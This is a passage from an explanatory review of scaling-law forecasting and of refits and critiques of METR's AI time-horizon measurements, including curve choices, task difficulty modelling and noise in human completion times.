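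The grids' advantage may not extend to other experiments. When Kricheli and colleagues drew designs of equal size from ten public collections of training runs, the grids predicted better in only half the comparisons. Better prediction also did not guarantee a believable exponent. On Wikipedia text, the exponent for the best model size was 0.36 with fixed ratios and 0.68 with the grid, and the grid's fit gave an irreducible loss of zero.

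### Predicting the loss of larger models

The most direct test of a scaling law is to fit it to small models and then train a larger one. The test is stronger if the researchers publish their forecast first, because they can't choose a fit that suits the result. Marin, an open project for training language models, has done this. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the project predicted the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the computing power of the training run. In 2026 it preregistered a predicted loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, a design in which only some of the parameters work on each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the model's loss was lower than predicted.

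The method has also worked outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to models of particle-physics data and then trained five more models with up to 113 times the largest budget in the fit. The law's predictions for these models were off by 0.26% on average and by 0.66% at most.

A small percentage reduction in loss can require much more computing power. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, a developer training a model with 10^22 operations would need nearly 50% more computing power to lower the loss by 1%, and about nine times as much to lower it by 5%. A loss forecast that is off by 5% is therefore of little use for planning, although it would look close on most charts.

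In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found errors of that size when they fitted Hoffmann's formula to two large sets of training runs and tested it on models with both more parameters and more data than the fitted runs. The average error was 2.5% on one set and 5.2% on the other, compared with about 0.8% for held-out runs inside the fitted range. The R² inside that range was above 0.99 for both sets.

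Part of the problem was the formula, which assumes that more data helps small and large models equally. Videau and colleagues found that it helps large models slightly more. They raised the sum of the size and data terms to a fitted power k:

L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1, this is Hoffmann's formula. The extra constant reduced the 5.2% error to 0.7%, but the 2.5% error only to 2.3%. The first test had three models and the second had seven, too few to show how well the new formula extrapolates in general.

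Poor training can hide a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. At each size, they tried many random combinations of training settings and kept the best. With 4 combinations per size they found no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. The law was clear with 64, but it predicted the larger model accurately only with 256. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

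Lourie and colleagues tried six ways of counting parameters and found that the choice made little difference to how well a scaling law predicts loss. This need not contradict the parameter-counting explanation of Kaplan's exponent, which concerns how the best model size grows. Learning-rate decay, by contrast, mattered much more for predicting loss than for dividing a compute budget. It hardly affected Porian's exponent, but it reduced the squared error of Lourie and colleagues' loss forecasts by 98%.

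Even well-tuned small models leave the irreducible loss uncertain. Lourie and colleagues repeated their fit with independent samples of 128 runs at each size. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different irreducible loss. When Porian and colleagues included two more measurements from smaller budgets, their estimate of the irreducible loss changed from 2.01 to 1.68.

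This uncertainty can change which design looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a model's normalization layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. Pre-norm did better than post-norm at the sizes they tested. When they let each design have its own irreducible loss, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm was ahead at larger sizes, but pre-norm stayed ahead when they required both designs to share one value. They chose pre-norm, giving more weight to the sizes near those they tested.

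Researchers also differ in what they call a success. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and tested it on models of 60 to 600 million. It describes the law as transferring cleanly, but the typical error was about 8% of the loss, compared with 5% on the runs used for fitting. The test was unusually hard, with some models seeing the same data 64 times, but the error was still about 40 times Marin's.

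### From loss to benchmark scores

A lower loss does not always mean a higher benchmark score. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks on which another team had tested models of different sizes. On 18 of them (39%), the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores were irregular. Some fell as the loss decreased, some rose and then fell, and some stayed flat and then rose suddenly. Others had no trend or were too noisy to show a clear one.

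The trend also depended on the experiment. On CoQA, a question-answering task, one training dataset looked better when the researchers measured loss on web text, and another looked better when they measured it on code. Some of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second project behaved differently there. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project but improved smoothly in the other, which used a different number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the second project showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss.

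Lourie, Hu and Cho based the 39% figure on the shape of each task's trend and did not test forecasts on held-out models. They acknowledge that better methods might make more tasks predictable. The BoolQ example also shows that a missing trend can reflect the choice of models rather than the task.

A team at Apple disputed the paper's conclusion with such a forecast. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models in 130 experiments, with up to 17 billion parameters, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They skipped the loss and related accuracy Q directly to computing power C:

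−log Q = A/C^α.

If α is 0.3, each tenfold increase in computing power halves −log Q, so an accuracy of 25% rises to 50% after one such increase and 71% after two. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled the scores so that random guessing counts as zero.

They fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and used it to predict the benchmark scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions) to 5.6 on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). A more flexible curve had an average error of 2.5 points, and each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks. The data therefore support short forecasts better than they support this formula.

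This reply covers a narrower case than the original criticism. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks, kept the training recipe fixed, and left out runs that scored less than five points above chance. They would therefore have no data to fit for a benchmark on which every small model is still guessing, and those are the tasks where sudden improvement is hardest to foresee. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites both papers and links the good forecasts to controlled conditions. Lourie and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that models with equal loss have similar abilities if they learned from the same data, but that this relationship fails when the data change. That limits the use of loss trends for comparing models from different developers.

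Other researchers have tried to improve the forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict scores from the losses on individual tokens, which an average hides. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, 44% below that of the usual S-shaped curves. Any method will have some error because benchmark scores are noisy. *Signal and Noise* (2025) predicted a 13-billion-parameter model's scores on 30 tasks and found larger errors on the noisier tasks.

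These laws have been tested least on the hardest benchmarks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that earlier work had not covered graduate-level science questions or olympiad programming. One new approach is to give small models hints so that they can solve some problems they would otherwise almost always fail. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) fits one law to scores with different amounts of help, then uses it to predict how larger models will do without hints.

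## Time horizons re-estimated from task-level results

METR publishes each model's record of passed and failed tasks, so others can refit the success curves behind its time horizons. Between December 2025 and October 2026, outside critics and METR's own researchers tried different curves, left out some tasks, and estimated how hard each task is for AI. The refits often changed individual models' horizons considerably, but none removed the exponential trend.

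### From passed tasks to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a later version of METR's original paper, give the success curve as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the chance that a model completes a task, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The equation simplifies to

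p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, p is one half. Solving for t gives the human time at which the model succeeds with probability p:

t = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon of any model METR had measured. A note by the statistician Alexander Barry for METR (2026) gives its 50% horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes, and the note's other figures imply a β of about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts success on 82% of attempts at one-hour tasks, 66% at four hours and 50% at twelve. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is 12 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 71 minutes, compared with three hours if β were 1.

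METR fits h and β for each model separately, by maximum likelihood. Some tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. In a note for METR (January 2026), Thomas Kwa, the original paper's first author, points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because the extra successes flatten the whole curve. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite had too few tasks to fit one well. A more flexible curve would also be harder to explain and slower to run, since METR's analysis involves some 300,000 fits.

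The formula gives a horizon for any success rate, even when the data cannot support the estimate. For Claude Opus 4.6, it puts the 99% horizon at 20 seconds. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty tasks among them.

### Fourteen tasks and an automatic trend

In the LessWrong post *How to game the METR plot*, Shashwat Goel (2025) objected that people were drawing large conclusions from very few tasks. During 2025, the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to about four. Only 14 of METR's tasks took humans between one and four hours, and the topics of those tasks were public. A developer could therefore raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, even without meaning to, and one or two extra successes would make a visible difference.

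Goel's main example was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the March 2025 results, with an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. It succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours, so that estimate looks too short. But it failed every task of two to four hours. There were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests, and Goel suspected that Anthropic had avoided training its models for such work. These failures pulled the whole fitted curve down, putting it below the 95% confidence intervals for the model's actual success rates on tasks of half an hour to two hours.

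This model's horizon also depended on how METR scored partial success. METR normally converts every result to a pass or fail. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead, the horizon was nearly two hours, though they thought this overstated the abilities of recent models.

Goel objected more broadly that the exponential trend follows "almost tautologically" from the logistic curve. To test this, Goel ignored which tasks each model had passed and used only its overall accuracy, the spread of task lengths and a fixed β of 0.7. The resulting trend line was still straight on semi-log axes.

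A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the logistic curve was not the cause. When the researcher replaced it with a straight line relating success to the logarithm of human time, many of the fits were poor and the error bars became very wide, but the horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter dropped the assumption of a fixed curve. This commenter estimated the success rate at each task length from tasks of similar length, kept every length at which the data were consistent with 50%, and took the middle of that range as the model's horizon. The intervals were somewhat wider than METR's, because tasks far from the 50% point no longer helped to locate it, but the trend was similar. Goel then accepted that the choice of curve probably didn't matter for the trend.

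The spread of task lengths explains why Goel's shortcut worked. If a suite's human times were spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, they would span about 16.7 doublings. Each additional 10% of tasks solved would then add 1.67 doublings to the horizon, multiplying it by 3.2. If models solve the shorter tasks and fail the longer ones, a steady rise in accuracy becomes exponential growth in the horizon, whichever curve the analyst uses.

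The steady rise is an empirical finding, because the line would have gone flat if new models had stopped improving for a year. But the conversion makes small differences in accuracy look large. One commenter noted that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's tasks, while Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about three times o3's and twice GPT-5's. The imaginary suite gives ratios of 2.8 and 1.8 for the same scores.

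Goel also doubted that human time predicts success on longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues had reported an R² of 0.83 between the logarithm of human time and the average success rate across models. A commenter repeated the calculation without the 66 shortest tasks, which take people less than a minute. The R² fell to 0.51, but the slope hardly changed, from −0.072 to −0.076 per doubling of human time. Kwa replied that a narrower range of task lengths lowers R² even when the relation is real. Because R² depends on the range of lengths included, neither value is a good guide to how well the curve fits.

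The complaint about the number of tasks was harder to answer, and Kwa agreed with it. In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The upper limit of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Other curves for Claude Opus 4.6

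Barry wrote the March 2026 note after METR found a mistake in its calculation. The fit included a regularization term, a penalty that grew with the square of β and so favoured shallow curves. On 3 March, METR removed the penalty's effect, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

A shallow curve overestimates a strong model's 50% horizon because most of the data come from tasks that the model usually completes. If the model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, a curve through that point reaches 50% at four hours when the slope β is 1, but at about ten hours when β is 0.6. For a weak model, most of the data are failures on tasks beyond its horizon, so a shallow curve underestimates the horizon.

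The corrected curve can still be too shallow because strong models occasionally fail very easy tasks. In a maximum-likelihood fit, a failure where the curve predicts 99.9% success lowers the log-likelihood ten times as much as a failure where it predicts 50%. Predicting less success on easy tasks reduces this penalty but flattens the curve. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so few results on long tasks offset the flattening.

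Barry demonstrated the problem by changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then tried other fits. One capped the chance of success at 99.5%, so that a failure on an easy task would be less surprising. Others used curves with different tails, minimized squared errors, or followed local success rates without assuming a particular curve. Another gave every model the same β. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Values marked "about" are calculated from percentage changes in the note.

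| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 12.0 hours | about 1.2 hours |
| Success limited to 99.5% | about 11.2 hours | about 1.3 hours |
| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | about 11.2 hours | about 1.1 hours |
| One β for all models | about 8.4 hours | about 1.6 hours |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | about 0.9 hours |
| Private tasks only, one β for all models | about 5.8 hours | about 1.1 hours |

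Across the curves Barry considered reasonable, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most other models' horizons varied less because they were further from the end of the task suite.

To compare the curves, Barry removed one task family at a time, refitted each model's curve and predicted its results on the missing family. The version with one slope, β, shared by all models had the lowest error on both measures. Fitting a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information. With a shared slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon. The two trends must then have the same doubling time, so their agreement is not separate evidence for the trend.

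The private-task estimates leave out the 34 public tasks, of 228 in total, because models may have been trained on them. This usually changed a model's 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that METR rates at eight hours each. On four of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%.

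Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Barry therefore treated the successes as genuine and the drop as an example of how much a few tasks can matter. This supports Goel's complaint about small numbers, even with the larger suite. Barry also found that estimates from reasonable choices of curve generally stayed inside METR's confidence intervals, and considered task selection a bigger source of uncertainty. METR now warns on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

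A simpler possibility is that models have a constant risk of failure for each minute a task takes a human. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that the success rate halves each time task length increases by a fixed amount. The 80% horizon would then always be 32% of the 50% horizon, or 3.9 hours for a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. This is much longer than any 80% horizon in the table.

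The half-life curve may suit other kinds of task better. Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested it on 3,840 attempts at 50 mathematical programming problems. They grouped problems that took humans similar times and found a median R² of 0.92 across the 22 best-covered AI configurations, which they call moderate support. Grouping averages away much of the scatter between problems, so the R² is little evidence of how well the curve predicts results on any single problem.

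### A separate difficulty for each task

All the fits in Barry's note use human time as the only measure of a task's difficulty. Kwa and colleagues had already found that human time doesn't fully capture difficulty. After they allowed for human time and each model's horizon, models still tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38.

In one small experiment, changing a task made it slower for people but easier for an AI model. The original task was to find a fact in a folder of reports. Researchers gave the files meaningless names and reworded the question so that it no longer named the report. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded 50% of the time, up from 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact report name given in the question, found no match in the report's text, and then guessed.

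Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on the 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families. Their starting point was the version with a shared slope. They then replaced its assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount with

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·f(log₂ t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. Each model has its own ability, α, while β and f are the same for all models. The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. METR used a straight line for f. Nguyen and Fithian used a flexible spline and required only that it never fall as tasks get longer.

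Barry had also tried a spline that could not change direction, but fitted one to each model separately. These splines did not predict better than the logistic curve with a shared slope, and Nguyen and Fithian think the separate fits were the likely reason. The results of all 26 models help determine the shape of a shared spline.

Their second fit is an item-response model, which also estimates each task's difficulty. That difficulty is the value of f for the task's human time, plus an adjustment for the task's family and another for the task itself. A 20-minute task that nearly every model fails can therefore be rated harder than a typical 20-minute task. The fit calculates a model's chance of success at a given length by averaging over the range of difficulties that new tasks of that length are likely to have.

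The item-response fit also allows for similar results across a model's repeated attempts at a task. If those attempts were independent and had the success rates predicted by the shared-slope curve, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%.

METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore largely describes which tasks a model can do, rather than how reliably it does any one of them.

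Because repeated attempts at a task are correlated, they add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. If the correlation were 0.5, for example, eight attempts would be worth about 1.8 independent ones. The item-response fit estimates the correlation from the data and gives less weight to tasks with many repeated attempts.

### Scoring the new fits

Nguyen and Fithian tested the fits with five-fold cross-validation, keeping each task family in one fold so that no fit was tested on close variants of the tasks used to estimate it. Two of their four scores measure errors in the predicted chances of success. The Brier score squares each error, and the log score penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily.

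The other two scores assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly. A failure on a task shorter than the horizon counts as an error, and so does a success on a longer one. For the 50% horizon, both errors have equal weight. For the 80% horizon, a failure on a shorter task has four times the weight of a success on a longer one, so the best horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

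Each score was calculated with three ways of weighting tasks and families, making 12 measures. The shared-slope curve did better than METR's original version on 11 of them, and both of the new fits did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12.

Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. Some of these models' new 50% horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. For most individual models, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the evidence comes mainly from combining all 26 models. The three success curves were nearly identical for the strongest models, so the new fits bear more on the middle of METR's historical trend than on the latest models.

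### Why a tenfold gain can mean little

The improvement came from an irregularity in how difficulty rises with human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, although it rises fairly steadily below and above that range. METR assumes a straight-line relation, so it predicts too steep a fall in success within the range.

To illustrate the effect on time horizons, suppose each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6 outside the flat region but by only 0.06 inside it. A model with a 3-minute horizon would then succeed on 45% of 30-minute tasks. A slightly better model that succeeds on 50% of them would have a 30-minute horizon, ten times as long. Another tenfold increase, to five hours, would be much harder, because the model with the 30-minute horizon succeeds on only 12% of five-hour tasks and would have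 to reach 50%.

Both increases cover the same distance on METR's chart, but the first requires much less improvement. Nguyen and Fithian make this point with their fitted curves, in which a model with a 4-minute horizon and one with a 15-minute horizon have similar chances of success at every task length. These curves are also nearly flat where they cross the 50% line, so small errors in measured success rates cause large errors in the estimated horizon.

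Nguyen and Fithian found that the abilities, α, from their item-response fit match METR's horizons surprisingly closely, given that the flat region might be expected to distort METR's line badly. When they rescaled the abilities to match the horizons as closely as possible, the R² was 0.996. A high R² is easy to get when the horizons cover such a wide range, but the abilities also lie visibly closer to METR's line than the horizons from the same item-response fit do.

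In METR's version with a shared slope, the logarithm of a model's horizon is α/β, which is the model's ability in different units. Nguyen and Fithian estimate ability in much the same way, then use their curved f to convert it into human time. Before that conversion, their estimates are close to METR's because ability depends on a model's results on all the tasks, while the flat region affects only part of the range.

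If difficulty is flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, METR's line is a better guide to general ability on its tasks than to the length of task a model can complete half the time. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend, which doesn't depend on this distinction. But they warn that difficulty could also be flat or rise steeply across some range of task lengths beyond the current suite, and a straight-line fit would not reveal this.

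### Two meanings of 80% success

Jonas Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a LessWrong post, claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Moss also fitted an item-response model, with a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Tasks of equal length varied greatly around that line. A task one standard deviation harder than average was as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. (The post's title refers to a separate argument about the shape of future growth.)

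Moss distinguished two ways to define a horizon. The "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of average difficulty. The "marginal" 80% horizon is the task length at which it would succeed on 80% of attempts at randomly chosen tasks, including unusually easy and hard ones.

Suppose a model has even odds on a four-hour task of average difficulty, and its odds double whenever the length halves. A third of tasks are average, a third are as easy as average tasks one-tenth as long, and a third are as hard as average tasks ten times as long. The model's success rates are then:

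| Human time | Easy tasks | Average tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% | 91% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 80% | 29% | 69% |
| 4 hours | 91% | 50% | 9% | 50% |

The typical 80% horizon is one hour, but the marginal one is only 24 minutes. Among one-hour tasks, success rates on the easy ones can't be much higher than 80%, while rates on the hard ones are far lower and reduce the average. At 50%, success rates have equal room to vary in either direction, so the two definitions give the same horizon.

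Moss argued that someone choosing tasks to delegate needs the marginal figure and that METR was reporting something close to the typical one. The estimates differed widely:

| Model | METR's 80% horizon | Moss, typical | Moss, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 minutes | about 110 minutes | about 5 minutes |

Kwa replied in the comments that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of each length, whether the tasks are easy or hard for AI. It doesn't calculate an average difficulty for each length, so it has no typical horizon. Barry agreed that the marginal horizon was the right target and argued that the variation between tasks already makes METR's curve shallower.

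The invented example supports them. A logistic curve fitted to the "all tasks" column has a β of about 0.6, compared with 1 for average tasks alone, and gives an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes. METR's procedure would therefore come close to the marginal answer without estimating the difficulty of any task. The match is only approximate because the true average is not exactly logistic.

Moss withdrew the description of METR's horizons as typical but also doubted that they were marginal, because METR does not explicitly average over task difficulties. The post's summary still contains the claim of a tenfold error.

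Barry had separately built a Bayesian version of METR's analysis, which combines the data with prior assumptions, and had also aimed to estimate the marginal horizon. For recent leading models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, while Moss's 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about one-eighth as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the gap came from errors in the human times. Moss counted those errors as real variation in difficulty, and more apparent variation shortens the marginal horizon. Barry treated tasks with only an estimated human time separately.

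The tenfold correction is therefore not established, and even its direction is uncertain. Moss thought that estimating the errors in human times from the public data would not settle this, because the data contain only one human time per task. The answer would depend mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions, as Moss thought 80% horizons already did.

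## Errors in the human completion times

METR's success curves have human completion time on the horizontal axis, and METR fits them as if those times were exact. Each time is either measured from a few people or estimated, and an error puts the task in the wrong place on the axis. Since January 2026, critics and METR staff have tried to work out how large these errors are and whether they change how fast the trend rises or only its height.

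### Where the times come from

METR uses three collections of tasks and times each one differently. The shortest tasks, called SWAA, take between one and 30 seconds. METR employees did each of them three or four times in a web app that stopped the clock as soon as they chose an answer. Most of the longer tasks belong to HCAST and take from one minute to about 30 hours. METR hired contractors to do these, gave them the same working environment as the AI models, and recorded their screens to prevent cheating. In the third collection, RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could. Kwa and colleagues therefore assign every RE-Bench task a time of eight hours, and count a model as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

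For an HCAST task, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is 2 hours 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because human times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, and because it predicts the models' success better.

The human completion times rest on few measurements. The original study had 286 successful attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, an average of about 3.5 for each task with at least one success. Where nobody succeeded, METR staff estimated the time from similar tasks or informal test runs. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. None of the 66 SWAA tasks needed an estimate in the original study, so the share among longer tasks is probably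 about 41%. METR's Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the share is higher still for the longest tasks.

### Witkin's objections and METR's answers

In *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), Nathan Witkin argues that the contractors METR timed were too few, and too much from one social circle, to represent software engineers in general, let alone "humans". METR found them mainly through its employees' professional contacts. For the whole of HCAST, 140 contractors made 563 attempts, about four each.

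Another complaint was about METR's pay, which was $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task received half their hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person received the full rate multiplied by that average. Witkin thinks hourly pay rewarded slow work and the speed bonus was too unlikely to offset this, but the arithmetic is less clear. For someone on $80 an hour and a task that averages four hours, the speed bonus is $320. Spending an extra hour earns $80, so it pays only if it lowers the chance of being fastest by less than 25 percentage points. Kwa and colleagues describe a different problem, that the scheme encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early because they could often earn more by moving on to another task.

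Witkin's best evidence that the times are too long comes from METR's appendix. Staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also compared contractors with the engineers who maintain one of its code repositories. The maintainers were about 5 to 18 times faster on four real issues, including one that took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

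METR accepts much of this. It says on its results page that its times probably overestimate what an expert would need, because the contractors knew so little about each task's background. It advises reading a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. On that reading, the maintainers' speed reflects a different reference group, not a timing error, and Kwa and colleagues found that AI results on the repository issues fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. Four issues from one repository are also too few to establish a conversion rate. But Witkin is right that the choice of reference group matters to anyone who wants to know what work a model can replace. At those ratios, a five-hour horizon in contractor time would be between 17 minutes and an hour of a maintainer's time.

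In METR's January 2026 note, Kwa adds that top engineers at AI companies would also be faster than the people METR timed, and that other reasonable conventions could change time horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. Kwa considers consistency more important than picking the ideal reference group.

Witkin also criticizes the tasks themselves, arguing that automatic scoring and forgiving conditions make them unlike real work. No model in the 2025 study scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks. But Kwa and colleagues had already reported that success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves, so messiness lowered scores without slowing improvement. Witkin estimated that around a third of the study's HCAST tasks have solutions online, which could inflate scores unevenly.

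### How noisy the times are

Witkin points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out uncertainty about human times, and expects that proper intervals would be enormous. Moss warns that the intervals in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also leave out this uncertainty, and did not have the raw data needed to widen them. However, the bootstrap already captures part of the error, because each task it redraws keeps the error in its recorded human time. It does not capture errors that many tasks share, and it cannot correct a bias.

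In the March 2026 METR note on time-horizon assumptions, Barry estimated the random error in human completion times. He assumed that each attempt's time equals the task's true length multiplied by log-normal noise, and estimated the size of the noise from tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the true length. By the same figures, the geometric mean of three successful attempts falls within a factor of 1.8 about 80% of the time.

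Barry checked the estimates using tasks that were estimated first and successfully completed later. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured times, so an estimate gives METR less information than timing a single person would. The estimates' real error could be larger, because the tasks that still depend on them include those that nobody managed to complete.

Noise of this kind probably makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. Suppose 40 tasks truly take 8 hours, 20 take 16, and 4 take 32. In each group, half of the recorded times are correct, a quarter are double the true time, and a quarter are half of it. The tasks recorded at 16 hours are then 10 true 8-hour tasks, 10 true 16-hour tasks and one true 32-hour task, and their typical length is about 12 hours. Because longer tasks are rarer, a long recorded time is more often an overestimate for a shorter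 task than an underestimate for a longer one.

Noise in the completion times also flattens the curve of success rate against task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 99% of 15-minute tasks, 90% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks, 10% of 16-hour tasks and 1% of 64-hour tasks, with equally many tasks of each length. If a quarter of the recorded times are four times too long and another quarter are four times too short, the tasks recorded at one hour include some that really take 15 minutes and some that take four hours, and the model's success rate on them drops from 90% to 82%. Its success rate on tasks recorded at 16 hours rises from 10% to 18%. The 50% horizon stays at four hours, but the 80% horizon falls from about 100 minutes to about 70.

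The 50% horizon stays the same in this example only because half the tasks are longer than the horizon and half are shorter. Few tasks are longer than a strong model's horizon, so flattening that model's curve lengthens its horizon.

### Capping lengths and adding noise

Barry tried two corrections. The simpler one lowered every human time above eight hours to exactly eight, because several tasks almost certainly take at least that long. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%, while older models' horizons and 80% horizons changed less. Some horizons still stayed above eight hours, which suggests that they don't result from a few wildly exaggerated times. However, the cap doesn't correct smaller errors, such as a two-hour task recorded as six hours, and lowering the times would reduce horizons somewhat even if the original times were right.

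The second correction, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), starts from the fact that noise is easy to add and impossible to remove. It has four steps:

1. Take the existing noise as known. Barry gave the logarithm of a single person's time a standard deviation of 0.78, which shrinks with the square root of the number of successful attempts, and gave estimates 1.05. He treated SWAA times as exact.
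2. Add random noise with λ times the existing variance to every human time, and make 200 such data sets for each value of λ.
3. Refit the time horizons and fit the curve exp(cλ) to the ratio between the new horizons and the original.
4. Set λ to −1, which stands for removing the existing noise. The corrected horizon is the original multiplied by exp(−c).

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's standard curve gave 7 hours 38 minutes after correction instead of about 12 hours. The other curves from Barry's note moved too:

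| Success curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | After SIMEX | After SIMEX, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Success limited to 99.5% | about 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Weibull curve | about 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| One β for all models | about 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

The four curves agree much more closely after correction, so a good part of their earlier disagreement probably came from noisy human times. The curve with a shared slope barely moved, since the strongest model's results alone can't flatten it. The 80% horizon on the full suite rose by 9% to 11% with the other three.

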